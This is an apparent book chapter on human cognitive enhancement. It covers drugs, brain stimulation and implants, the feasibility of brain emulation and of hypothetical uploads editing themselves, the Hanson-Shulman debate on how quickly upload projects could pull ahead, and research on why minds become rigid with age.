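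### Drugs and electrical stimulation

Drugs are much easier to try. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled experiments in which healthy, rested adults took a stimulant or a placebo. Methylphenidate, a common treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), improved performance on mental tests by 0.21 standard deviations, and modafinil, which doctors prescribe for narcolepsy, by 0.12. On an IQ scale those gains would be about 3 and 2 points, while the drug lasted. Amphetamine had no clear benefit.

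Stimulants may help even less with harder problems. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) asked 40 healthy volunteers to fill an imaginary knapsack with the most valuable set of items it could carry, a puzzle in which an obvious first choice often rules out the best answer. On stimulants, people spent longer and moved more items in and out, but they chose their moves less well. Research is more like the knapsack puzzle than a test of reaction time, so these drugs would be a poor way to make researchers better at developing drugs.

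The same pills can do far more for people with ADHD or narcolepsy, whose attention or wakefulness is impaired. Bostrom explains in his 2014 book, quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, that a healthy brain is harder to improve because its performance depends on a delicate balance of many factors, especially during embryonic development. He says careful tuning is therefore more likely to improve it than flooding it with some substance.

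Electrical stimulation has produced larger effects in small groups of patients. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat, Michael Kahana and colleagues worked with 25 people who already had electrodes in their brains because of severe epilepsy. A computer monitored their brain activity as they learned lists of words, and stimulated the temporal lobe only when they seemed likely to forget a word. Their recall improved by about 15 per cent. However, epilepsy often damages memory, and the computer worked by correcting lapses, so it would have less to correct in people who have fewer of them.

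Stimulating the brain through the scalp needs no surgery, but its effects on healthy people are inconsistent, and improving one ability can impair another. When Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh (2013) stimulated volunteers who were learning an invented set of number symbols, current over the back of the brain made learning faster but left people less able to use the symbols automatically. Current over the front had the opposite effect. Drugs that reopen critical periods might involve a similar trade-off.

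### Implants

More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. Most of them can follow speech much better than before, though the sound is cruder than in normal hearing. Implants that read signals from the brain are newer. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues used them to decode the attempted speech of a woman who could no longer talk intelligibly because of motor neurone disease. She reached 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation, and about one word in four was wrong with a large vocabulary. The device was a great improvement for her, but a healthy person would communicate better by speaking.

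Engineers will probably raise that speed, and an implant might one day carry words faster than a mouth can. The extra speed might not help anyone think, though. Bostrom argues that healthy people already take in information through their eyes far faster than they can make sense of it, so a faster connection would not speed up their understanding. To do that, an implant would have to take over some of the thinking, for example by holding items that working memory drops, and nobody has built one that does. The user's brain would also need to learn to work with the implant, and the monkeys that steered cursors with their motor cortex needed days of carefully staged training to produce unfamiliar patterns of activity.

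Surgery is also a practical obstacle, because opening the skull carries a small risk of bleeding and infection. A paralysed person may sensibly accept that risk, but a healthy researcher probably would not. Trials therefore recruit people with disabilities, and engineers learn mainly how to restore lost abilities.

### Did evolution leave any room?

The weak effects of drugs fit a general argument against enhancement. Natural selection has been adjusting the brain for a very long time. If a small chemical change made people cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have spread to everyone by now. The brain should therefore be near a local optimum, a design that no small change can improve, although a very different design might still be better. On this view, any simple enhancement either fails or has a hidden drawback.

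Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg took this argument seriously, and in 2009 they listed the circumstances in which it fails. Sometimes a change had a real drawback in the past that no longer matters. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, which was a serious drawback for ancestors who often went hungry but matters little to someone with plenty of food. A larger head once endangered mother and child at birth, but surgeons can now deliver the baby by caesarean section. Changes that natural selection prevented for such reasons may be worth making today.

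Evolution also selected for leaving more descendants, which has little to do with solving equations. And it could not reach every good design, because it works by small steps that each have to bring an advantage. Bostrom, quoted on the site organism.earth, goes further and says humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He reasons that humans filled this niche because they got there first. That makes it unlikely that they are the cleverest animals that could exist, but the next improvement could still be hard to find.

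Embryo selection gives more direct evidence. Siblings inherit different genetic variants and differ in predicted intelligence, so most people cannot be at a peak that no small genetic change would improve. Some of the variation is probably due to slightly harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed, and avoiding those need not have a downside. Other variants may involve a trade-off. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the group behind the 2019 calculation, warns that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ goes with higher risks of anorexia and autism. The local-optimum argument is strongest against a single pill and weaker against selecting many variants that already exist in healthy people.

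### Would people run the loop?

Even a method that worked would need people willing to use it for several generations. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, says scientists are divided over embryo selection and professional bodies increasingly oppose the companies' promises. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Polygenic scores and PGT-P*, British law allows clinics to test embryos for single-gene and chromosomal disorders but not to rank them by polygenic scores. Many people connect the practice with the early twentieth-century eugenics movement, which led to forced sterilisation and mass murder.

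Surveys cited on the EA Forum found that between 13 and 28 per cent of the public approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that people once disapproved of IVF to a similar degree, and that approval rose sharply after the first IVF baby was born in 1978. Opinion on embryo testing could shift in the same way. But parents would have to wait years to learn whether selecting for intelligence had any effect, whereas the birth of a healthy baby immediately showed that IVF worked.

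Unequal access weakens the feedback as well as making it less acceptable. Selection costs $50,000 or more, so it is available mainly to the rich, and a few hundred children a year would be a tiny fraction of the world's future researchers. Subsidies would spread the benefit and strengthen the loop, but governments would have to support something many voters oppose. Parents may also prefer to select for health, and selecting for several traits at once reduces the gain in each.

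The most serious objection to the stronger methods is that the children cannot agree to the experiment. Harm from iterated selection or heavy editing might not appear until middle age, so a cautious regulator would want to follow the first generation for decades before allowing a second step, and one round could take 50 years instead of 30. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, went to prison, and most countries with relevant rules forbid what he did. Iterated selection would also tend to produce children only distantly related to the couple who raised them, which many parents would not want.

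The selected children would also have their own plans. Someone born with an unusual talent for science could become a violinist or a banker, or decide that her parents were wrong to choose her genes and refuse to do the same to anyone else.

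## What copying and editing would add for an upload

A person who alters her own brain has no backup if the change goes wrong, and each round of embryo selection takes about 30 years. An upload, a working copy of a particular brain run on a computer, would avoid both limits. It could test a change on a copy of itself in an afternoon and go back to the original if the change failed. Nobody has uploaded a human, and neuroscientists reject the best-known claim to have uploaded a fly.

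### How far brain emulation has come

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes the method that many people expect to work first. Technicians would freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model that reproduces how neurons behave. This would destroy the brain. Scanning a living brain in enough detail would require technology that is not yet in sight.

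*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, but an emulation has to do so through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing. Editing a simulation would therefore reveal little about what the same edit would do to the brain.

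Their minimum requirements for an emulation include an accurate wiring diagram, interacting chemical signals, and connections that grow and disappear with experience. The last is essential here because a copy that could not learn could not improve itself.

The simplest candidate is *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and attempts to simulate the worm go back more than 25 years, according to Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*. The best models can crawl realistically and respond to simple sensory cues. Simulation is difficult partly because the wiring does not fully determine the activity. When Randi and colleagues measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of the worm's neurons, the signals often differed from what the diagram predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that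 act outside synapses. In April 2026, The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* still proposed the worm for a "first actual attempt" at modelling a whole brain from its molecules and wiring.

An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, according to the online edition of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. In March 2026 the American company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), its chief executive claims "91% behavior accuracy" for a virtual fly built from a published wiring diagram and very simple model neurons. He concedes that it cannot form long-term memories. Nobody had scanned the body the brain came from, so the team could not trace the nerve cells that drive its muscles.

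Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that a virtual fly's realistic walking is little evidence about the nervous system connected to it. They connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body, sending signals from the body to the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained a separate artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. All the learning happened in the added network, so random wiring would have worked just as well as the worm's.

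According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon used the same kind of training to join its parts, and its head of engineering agreed that the result was not a full copy of a fly. Amateurs later connected a newer fly wiring diagram to video games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that one of these simulated flies had trained on a single track of its game and made little use of what it saw.

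The mouse models are much larger but less faithful to any one animal. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that a Japanese supercomputer ran a model of the mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its builders used databases of cell types and connections rather than copying a particular mouse. The largest piece of mouse brain anyone has densely reconstructed is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the whole.

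Progress may speed up. A 2023 estimate put mapping a whole mouse brain at up to 17 years and billions of dollars, but Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that new methods could do it in about five years for $100 million. It also predicts that the first human brain will run on a computer within a few decades. But a human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's, and simulating one takes more than a map. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that researchers can take as long as they like to map dead tissue, but recording every neuron in a living mammal will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

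### One round of self-editing

If a faithful human upload did exist, each of its connection strengths would be a number that it could read and change, which people cannot do with their own synapses. It could check each change on a copy, but it would still have to understand what the numbers do.

Hanson described the other advantages in an essay for the magazine Extropy (1994). An upload could save backups, move to a new body and run many times faster than a brain. At 100 times normal speed, a year of study would take less than four days. A copy would also start with everything the original knew. If long experience wears minds down, an upload could go back to an earlier backup.

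Imagine an upload who suspects that she would learn faster if the connections in her hippocampus strengthened more readily. She saves her state and starts two copies from it. In one, she raises the rate of strengthening by 5 per cent. Both copies then spend a month learning Finnish, which takes about seven hours at 100 times normal speed, and take the same exam. She repeats the comparison with fresh copies and other subjects, such as chemistry and music. If the edited copies do better overall, she makes the change in herself. If not, she discards it and tries another.

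Experiments on people rarely give clean comparisons. In the valproate trial, volunteers learned a second set of note names after swapping treatments, and the first set seemed to interfere with it. With an upload, researchers could restore a copy saved before the first training and teach it the same set under the other treatment, with no earlier learning to interfere.

Chance would still mislead an upload who tried enough edits. If she tests 1,000 edits that do nothing and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in 20, about 50 will pass. Repeating the test on those 50 will leave two or three, so she needs several rounds of testing before she can trust an improvement.

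The process is recursive only if a successful edit also makes the upload better at finding the next edit. Learning neuroscience faster would probably help with that, but learning Finnish faster may not.

### The proposed edits

In an online discussion, someone guessed that Yudkowsky would improve himself explosively if he could back up, branch and edit himself. Another participant asked what Yudkowsky would change, and a third spent five minutes listing ideas. Nobody has tested these ideas, but they are useful because they are specific.

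The simplest edit would be to add neurons everywhere. An upload would have to know how many to add, what to connect them to and how they should learn. Neurons with random connections would add noise, and in the wrong place they might cause something like a seizure. Neurons that started with almost no influence and gained it through learning would be safer, but the adult brain's learning rules may not be able to use them. Even if the method worked, it would be much like buying a bigger computer. The sceptic in the discussion pointed out that this involves no special feedback loop, since being cleverer does not by itself provide more hardware.

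He also suggested studying the brains of very clever people and imitating them. That would require scans of many such people and a way to tell which differences matter. Recursive improvement most needs a way to improve the cleverest mind, and imitation would help that mind least because it has nobody better to imitate.

A third idea is to shift computing power from regions that handle vision and movement to regions that handle abstract thought. But a faithful model of a region does not think better just because it has more computing power. The upload would have to use the extra power to add neurons, which raises the problems above, or to run the region faster than its neighbours, which would disrupt the timing between them. She would also need to know what each region contributes. Reading depends on visual cortex, and many people picture a problem while they solve it, so cutting back on vision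 might damage the thinking she wanted to improve.

Removing fatigue sounds easier. The model could delete the waste products that neurons produce and supply unlimited energy, so that the upload never needed to rest. But sleep also seems to help the brain store memories, so a sleepless upload might work longer but retain less. An upload who used to sleep eight hours a night would gain at most 50 per cent more waking time, and running 50 per cent faster would give her the same benefit. A related suggestion was to find out what happens in her brain when she is working at her best and to switch that state on at will. She would have to check that it improved her work as well as her confidence, since the volunteers who took stimulants worked longer on the knapsack puzzle but chose worse moves.

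Pruning would remove neurons that seem to contribute little. One suggestion is to make pruned copies that are slightly less able but need only a tenth of the computation, and give them 90 per cent of the thinking, leaving the rest to the original. Total computation would fall to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of its previous level, so the same hardware could do about five times as much thinking. Pruning requires a good test of how much each neuron contributes, but little knowledge of how the brain works. However, a neuron that matters once a year, in an emergency or a rare kind of problem, would look useless in most tests. The original would also have to check the copies' work, which could use up much of the saving.

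The most precise proposal was to search the brain for circuits that do something simple, such as firing whenever any input does or keeping a rhythm, and replace them with short pieces of code. The upload would need to know how each circuit behaves in every condition, including under stress or after years of learning. Ordinary code would not change with experience unless she built that in. The worm's chemical signals also suggest that a circuit may affect neurons it isn't wired to. The proposer suggested restoring the backup if a replacement went wrong, which works if the upload notices the problem.

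### Copying a mind without understanding it

These difficulties arise because copying a mind may not require understanding how it thinks. Hanson compares uploading to moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can move an old payroll program by translating each basic instruction, without knowing how the program calculates tax. It will run on the new machine, but if the tax rules change, she will not know which line to edit. Similarly, an upload's makers would need a good model of neurons and synapses, but they might know very little about how billions of them produce an idea.

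Most edits would therefore be trial and error on a system whose parts are closely interdependent. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could modify a brain well without superhuman intelligence. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he also objected to the claim that engineers would quickly make uploads hundreds or thousands of times more efficient. He argued that a technology able to do that without driving uploads mad would also be powerful enough to upgrade them.

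Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, so engineers could greatly reduce the computation it required by removing the excess. This seems right, since someone can discover by trial that a model neuron works just as well with half its chemistry left out. But that would make the upload easier to run without making it more intelligent.

Another reply is that an upload could rely on blind trial and error if copies were easy to make. Evolution produced the brain this way, without understanding it, and an upload could test thousands of changes in the time evolution takes to produce one generation. The trials need not stay blind, either. Carl Shulman, who later wrote the embryo selection paper with Bostrom, pointed out in the same debate that researchers could experiment on working emulations to learn exactly how human minds work. The main obstacle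 in neuroscience today is recording enough of a living brain, and researchers could record everything in an upload.

But even if copies were easy to make, some edits would take a long time to test. A vocabulary test takes an hour, while it may take ten years to find out whether someone has become a better scientist. An edit that made a scientist slightly more stubborn might help her finish projects for two years and then keep her working on a bad theory for eight. At 1,000 times normal speed, ten years of thinking would take less than four days, but testing 1,000 edits this way would still require computing 10,000 years of thought. Greater speed also would not shorten experiments that require growing cells or waiting for patients to recover.

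Sanity and wisdom are harder still to test, since an edited copy may not notice that its own judgement has got worse. Shulman suggested that earlier versions could test later ones. That should catch obvious damage, but an earlier version might also reject a real improvement because it could not follow the new copy's reasoning. Quick tests have the opposite problem: they may approve edits that improve test scores and little else.

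### Faster, more numerous or better

Three of the proposed edits would mainly make an upload faster or reduce the computing power she needs. Removing fatigue would give her more working hours, and pruning and replacing circuits would let more copies run on the same hardware. Adding neurons, shifting resources between regions, imitating better brains and perhaps controlling her mental state are attempts to improve the quality of her thought.

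Speed and numbers would still matter a lot. Civilisation's loop has depended on a growing number of researchers (L in the growth equation for knowledge), and copying could increase that number very quickly. But copies of one person would often have the same ideas and miss the same mistakes. Hanson expects this to put them at a disadvantage in creative work.

A faster upload would not necessarily be able to think thoughts that were beyond her before. If she can hold four items in short-term memory, she will still hold four at 1,000 times the speed. She could get around the limit as S.F. did, or by using paper, but each method would help only with certain problems. Yudkowsky's first reaction to uploads was that they are "just people in silicon instead of carbon", and that a world full of them would be more of the same but faster.

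Gains in speed and numbers could also lead to better minds. A million fast researchers might work out how the brain produces thought and use that knowledge to edit their own minds. That would be recursive self-improvement even in Yudkowsky's strict sense, but nobody knows how long it would take.

### How fast uploads would change the world

Hanson and Shulman both expect uploads to transform the economy, even if uploads don't make themselves smarter at first. They disagree mainly about how quickly a leading project would increase its lead over the others.

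Hanson expects dozens of groups to compete and their discoveries to leak, so the leader is unlikely to be much more than a year ahead. After some large early savings, most improvements would be small and increasingly hard to find. Once uploads were cheaper than human workers, people would make as many as they could finance, and wages would fall sharply. The economy would then settle into a faster rate of growth, as it did after farming and industry arrived.

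Shulman thinks the leading project could use its own uploads to make uploads cheaper. He describes the process with three quantities. The stock of knowledge s is the number of researcher-years spent on improving the design, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of uploaded researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s).

Better designs raise e, which puts more researchers to work on better designs. Shulman argues that diminishing returns may use up the gains if there is little hardware, but that positive feedback causes an intelligence explosion if there is enough. He expects a government to take over any such project and give it a large share of the country's computers.

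As an example, suppose that efficiency, e, rises with the square root of the stock of knowledge, s, so that returns diminish, and that the project starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware for 1,000 uploaded researchers. The stock of knowledge would take 8.3 years to double and another 11.7 years to double again, and efficiency would take 620 years to rise 32-fold. With 1,000 times as much hardware, each step would take a thousandth of the time, so the 32-fold rise would take about seven months.

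More hardware does not change the shape of this curve, because each doubling still takes longer than the last. Whether growth eventually slows depends on how e rises with s, which nobody has measured. But Shulman is right that a sudden increase in hardware could produce centuries of ordinary progress in months, even with diminishing returns. The equation also assumes that researchers never have to wait for physical experiments, which is more plausible for writing better emulation software than for building new chips.

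Hanson objected that owning uploads gives a project no special advantage in improving them. A project that uses 1,000 uploads for its own research gives up the money it could have earned by hiring them out, and any rich competitor can pay for research too. Shulman answered that competitors could not buy the same research at the same price while only one project knew how to make cheap uploads. His answer is convincing for as long as the method stays secret, so the dispute is largely about how long that would be.

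Shulman also thinks that copies of a few carefully chosen people could cooperate on an unprecedented scale, and that returning to saved states would keep their aims from drifting. Hanson doubts this because twins quarrel and ideological movements split. An upload who returns to a saved state also loses whatever she has learned since.

Hanson's scenario assumes that no other form of machine intelligence has arrived first. That assumption now looks doubtful, because human emulation is probably decades away and AI is advancing quickly.

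### What happens to the failed copies

Hanson predicted in Extropy that most early attempts at uploading would get important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, and that the resulting minds would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Later, every harmful edit would produce another damaged mind. Yudkowsky called cutting corners and checking whether the emulation stayed sane "completely unethical", and said it involved torture and murder.

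The objection assumes that uploads can suffer. Chalmers argues that they probably can if they work the way the brain does. He imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with parts that do exactly the same job. The person would behave normally throughout, and it is hard to believe that their consciousness would vanish when one particular neuron was replaced, or fade without their noticing. People who think consciousness has to be biological would disagree, but an experimenter would need to be very confident that they were right before ignoring a copy's pleas to stop.

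Hanson thinks it is not obviously wrong to experiment on a willing upload, or on oneself. Consent counts for more here than usual, because the copy remembers agreeing. She may still change her mind once she learns what the edit has done to her, and a bad enough edit could leave her unable to say so. The first uploads would also have no memory of an earlier trial to guide them.

Discarding a healthy copy raises a different problem. Hanson suggests that uploads might come to see it as little worse than forgetting a party because they had drunk too much. That is plausible for a copy that has existed for an afternoon, but one that has spent ten years testing whether an edit made her a better scientist has ten years of memories, and probably friends. Deleting the rejected copies would therefore be most like killing people in long tests, which are the ones an upload would most need. She could let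 those copies live, but then every long test would add to the number of people her hardware had to support.

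## Why minds become set in their ways

Testing a deep change to an upload could take decades of experience, and people with that much experience often find it hard to change how they think. There are at least three possible reasons, which usually occur together. Ageing damages brain tissue, a lifetime of learning leaves more memories to search and more habits to override, and people with few years left have less reason to try things whose benefits come slowly. Healthy tissue would remove only the first, so it matters how much of the lost flexibility comes from the other two.

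### Telling the causes apart

Comparing young and old people cannot separate the causes, because the two groups differ in all three ways. But each cause implies different predictions.

| Cause | Who should be less flexible | What should restore flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged tissue | Anyone with an older or less healthy brain, however little they have learned | Repairing the tissue |
| Accumulated learning | People who have learned more than others of the same age | Forgetting, or a task where old knowledge does not apply |
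| Less time ahead | Anyone who expects little time, at any age | Learning that more time remains |

Laboratory rats provide a fairly clean test of whether damage from ageing alone makes minds less flexible. Because they live in much the same cages all their lives, an old rat has not learned much more than a young one, and it presumably doesn't know how long it has left to live. In 2002 Morgan Barense and colleagues taught rats to find food in bowls by attending to either the smell or the digging material, then switched which feature mattered. Old rats as a group adapted more slowly than young ones, although some did just as well. So ageing tissue can probably reduce flexibility by itself. But people learn far more than caged rats and know that they will die, so these factors may also make people less flexible.

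### How abilities change with age

Fluid intelligence declines through most of adult life. Munnell's *Understanding the Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Age* reports that reactions and working memory start to weaken in people's 30s or 40s, and that declines in fluid intelligence are widespread by their 50s and 60s. Crystallized intelligence, by contrast, tends to rise or stay level into the 70s and 80s, unless a disease such as dementia impairs it.

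In *Age-Related Increases in Verbal Knowledge Are Not Associated With Word Finding Problems*, Shafto, James and colleagues (2016) found both patterns in 708 healthy adults. Nonverbal puzzles tested the participants' fluid intelligence, and telling real words from invented ones tested their crystallized intelligence.

| Age | Puzzles (out of 46) | Words (out of 60) | Went to university |
|---|---|---|---|
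| 18–39 | 37.1 | 51.6 | 75% |
| 40–64 | 33.2 | 54.2 | 64% |
| 65–88 | 26.2 | 54.3 | 47% |

This is a cross-sectional study, which tests people of different ages at the same time. Its weakness is that the groups can differ in more than age. The last column shows that the older people had less education when they were young, so they might have scored lower than today's young adults even at the same age. The Flynn effect gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. The youngest and oldest groups were 45 years apart on average, and at three IQ points a decade, people born that far apart would differ by 13.5 points, or 0.9 standard deviations, at the same age. The actual gap on the puzzles was about 2.6 standard deviations of the young group's scores, so differences between generations could explain about a third of it. They might explain more, because scores on some abstract puzzles rose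 faster than average, but probably not all of it.

A longitudinal study avoids this problem by testing the same people again as they age. The psychologist K. Warner Schaie began one in Seattle in 1956 and found that most abilities held up until about 60, much longer than his cross-sectional comparisons suggested. But longitudinal studies can understate decline, because people do better on a test they have taken before and those in poor health tend to drop out. Timothy Salthouse argued in 2009 that some abilities start to decline in the 20s or 30s once researchers allow for practice. Estimates of when decline starts differ between the two methods, but both show a clear decline in old age.

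Late in 2025, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski asked when people are at their best overall. They took the age curves of 16 psychological traits from existing studies, converted them to a common scale and combined them into an index, which peaked between about 55 and 60. Gignac (2025) writes in *Worried about turning 60?* that overall functioning starts to decline at about 65 and declines faster after 75.

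The result depends partly on how much each trait counts. *When do humans reach their psychological peak?* (Petrova, 2026) describes two versions of the index. One gave 55 per cent of the weight to intelligence tests and the rest to core personality traits, such as conscientiousness. In that version, 85-year-olds scored far below 18-year-olds. The other included skills that come with experience, such as financial literacy and moral reasoning, and the two age groups scored about the same. Scores on both versions peaked late in middle age, but most of the data were cross-sectional.

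The index measures readiness for a senior job more than the ability to keep improving. Cognitive flexibility, measured by how well people work out changing rules, falls with age, and so does the desire to think hard for its own sake. But not every kind of stubbornness increases. Petrova notes that older people are much better than younger ones at abandoning a failing project they have already invested in.

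### Does a fuller memory slow people down?

In *The myth of cognitive decline* (2014), the linguist Michael Ramscar and his colleagues argued that older adults' test results change because they know more and so have more to search through in memory. In their view, psychologists had mistaken this effect for a decline in ability. The Conversation's *The Myth of Age-Related Cognitive Decline* compares memory to a library, where every extra book makes the others harder to find.

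The evidence came mainly from simulations. According to *Is Age-Related Mental Decline Not As Bad As We Think?* (2014), one learning model was trained on 1.5 million words to represent a 21-year-old, and another on 29 million to represent a 70-year-old. The second model took longer to retrieve words. *Countering the idea of inevitable age-related cognitive decline* (2014) quotes the researchers as saying that ageing hardware could not have caused the slowdown, because the models ran on computers.

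So learning alone can slow a system down, but it may not slow people down as much as it slowed the simulation. *Is Age-Related Mental Decline Not As Bad As We Think?* objects that the simulation assumes people keep meeting new words at a predictable rate, as if they read random books all their lives. Most people read about what already interests them, so a real 70-year-old may have far fewer words to search through than the model did.

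Ramscar's group also studied a memory test in which people learn pairs of words. Average scores on one such test fall from 78 per cent among people in their 20s to 70 per cent among people in their 30s, which is surprisingly early for damage to the brain. Ramscar, Sun and colleagues, in *The mismeasurement of mind*, explain the drop with a standard rule for learning associations:

change in a link = learning rate × (outcome − prediction).

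For the link from "jury" to "eagle", the outcome is 1 if "eagle" follows and 0 if it does not. The prediction is the sum of the links to "eagle" from everything present at the time. Whenever someone hears "jury" without "eagle", the link gets weaker, and it can fall below zero. For example, if the other things present predict "eagle" with a total strength of 0.2 and "eagle" does not follow, the link from "jury" would have to reach −0.2 to make the prediction correct.

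In the simulation, "jury" appeared mostly with "duty" and "summons", and its link to "eagle" eventually became negative. A person with the same experience would have to unlearn this negative link before she could remember "jury–eagle". By this account, experience teaches people which words do not go together, which makes arbitrary pairs harder to learn.

If that is right, people of the same age with less experience of a language should be better at learning its word pairs. Ramscar and colleagues compared 20 native German speakers, aged about 45 on average, with 20 Chinese speakers of about the same age who had learned German as a second language. The Chinese speakers scored less than half as high on a German vocabulary test, yet they did better overall at learning German word pairs. Older participants with doctorates, who had probably read more, did worse than those without.

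These findings are striking, but the results for the hardest pairs fit the theory badly. If experience does the most harm to learning the least related pairs, the second-language speakers should have had their largest advantage there, but they did worse on the very hardest ones. Ramscar and colleagues suggest that these speakers turned to Chinese for help and found the words equally unrelated in that language, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. The groups were also small, and people who emigrate and learn a distant language may have unusually good memories.

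Shafto and colleagues tested the theory on a common complaint of older people. They showed participants 50 famous faces and counted how often a person knew a name but could not produce it. The share of these failures rose from 39 per cent in the youngest group to 56 per cent in the oldest. People who knew more words had less trouble, although this benefit disappeared by about age 69. If a crowded memory were responsible, they should have had more trouble. When Shafto and colleagues controlled for vocabulary, the effect of age became stronger, so knowledge seems to have masked some of the decline.

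Ramscar's simulations dealt mostly with recognising words, while Shafto's participants had to produce them, so the theory could still be right about some tasks. *The myth of cognitive decline with aging?* (2014) similarly accepts the argument for word tasks but not for declines in attention and processing speed.

Older people can also answer slowly for reasons that have little to do with memory. In *Paper-Based Assessment of the Effects of Aging on Response Time*, adults aged 64 to 75 judged whether strings of letters were words. They gathered evidence for their decisions as quickly as adults aged 18 to 36, but answered later because they were more cautious and because the other steps, such as reading the letters and moving a hand, took 53 milliseconds longer. People with larger vocabularies gathered evidence faster, again the opposite of what a crowded memory should produce.

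Older people can retrieve as much as younger ones if they have enough time. *Structural differences in the semantic networks of younger and older adults* describes experiments in which people named as many members of a category as they could. In one minute, a group aged 66 to 94 averaged 17.9 words, and a group aged 29 to 65 averaged 21.2. In a separate study where people had ten minutes to name animals, those in their late 60s and 70s averaged 89.6 and young adults averaged 90.7.

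Older people's knowledge is also organised differently. Wulff, De Deyne and colleagues (2022), in *Using Network Science to Understand the Aging Lexicon*, asked four young and four older adults for associations to 3,000 words each. The older adults' networks of associations were larger, with fewer connections per word and longer routes between words. Wulff and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say how much of cognitive ageing comes from accumulated experience. A sparser network could result from learning more rare words or from old links becoming hard to retrieve.

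### Fewer years to explore

Even a healthy person should explore less when they have fewer years left. Suppose a researcher gets 10 good results a year with her usual method. Learning a new one would take a year, during which she would get no results. The new method has a one in four chance of then giving her 16 a year, and if it doesn't, she would go back to the old one. She would lose 10 results by trying it and gain an average of 1.5 in each later year. With eight years left, she would gain 10.5 over the seven years after learning it, so trying it is barely worthwhile. With seven years left, she would gain only 9, so she should keep her usual method.

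Experiments show that people respond to how much time they have left. In 2014 Robert Wilson and colleagues gave young adults a choice between two gambles. The participants tried the less familiar gamble more often when they had six choices left than when they had one. Their brains and knowledge were the same in both cases, so only the remaining time could explain the difference.

The psychologist Laura Carstensen and her colleagues have found something similar over longer periods. Older people usually prefer to spend free time with someone they know well, while younger people are more open to meeting someone new. When younger people imagined they were about to move far away, they preferred familiar company too. In a 1999 study, older people who imagined that a medical advance would give them another 20 years of life no longer preferred familiar company.

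A preference that reverses during a single interview cannot be caused by damaged tissue. But choosing whom to spend time with is much easier than adopting a new theory, and what people say about an imagined situation may differ from what they would do. No one has tested whether older people would take up new ways of thinking if they actually had 20 extra years to live.

### Water jars and chess positions

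People can also become set in their ways within minutes, too quickly for age or a shortened future to be the cause. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published a series of experiments in which people had to measure out a given amount of water using three jars. In one problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21 units to leave 106, then use the smallest jar to remove 3 units twice.

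After giving people several problems with the same solution, Luchins asked them to measure out 20 units using jars of 23, 49 and 3 units. The practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is much easier to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. In the figures that textbooks usually quote, 83 per cent of people who had practised the long method used it on problems like this, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of people who had not.

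The long method failed on the next kind of problem. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, it gives 42, while pouring 3 units from the first jar leaves the right amount. About 64 per cent of the practised group failed to solve this problem, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Luchins also had some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers after the practice problems. Many of them then noticed the short solution, which they had still been able to find but had stopped looking for.

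Chess players can stay fixed on a familiar solution even while they believe they are looking for a better one. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed strong players a position and asked for the quickest checkmate. The position contained a well-known five-move mate, in which the king's own pieces trap it, and a less familiar mate in three moves. Players who had found the familiar mate said they were searching for a faster one, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the solution they had already found. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar mate no longer worked, players of similar strength could find the shorter one.

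This suggests that a person's first idea directs her attention towards whatever fits it, and that she may not notice. Trying harder would then help little, because she would keep examining the things that fit her first idea.

Expertise makes such ruts possible, since someone who has never seen the five-move pattern cannot get stuck on it. In a related 2008 study, the same researchers found that the familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. But the stronger the players were, the less likely they were to get stuck. The best players knew the familiar pattern as well as anyone, but they were better at finding alternatives. So a long career of learning doesn't have to end in a rut, at least where the learner keeps meeting opponents who exploit her mistakes.

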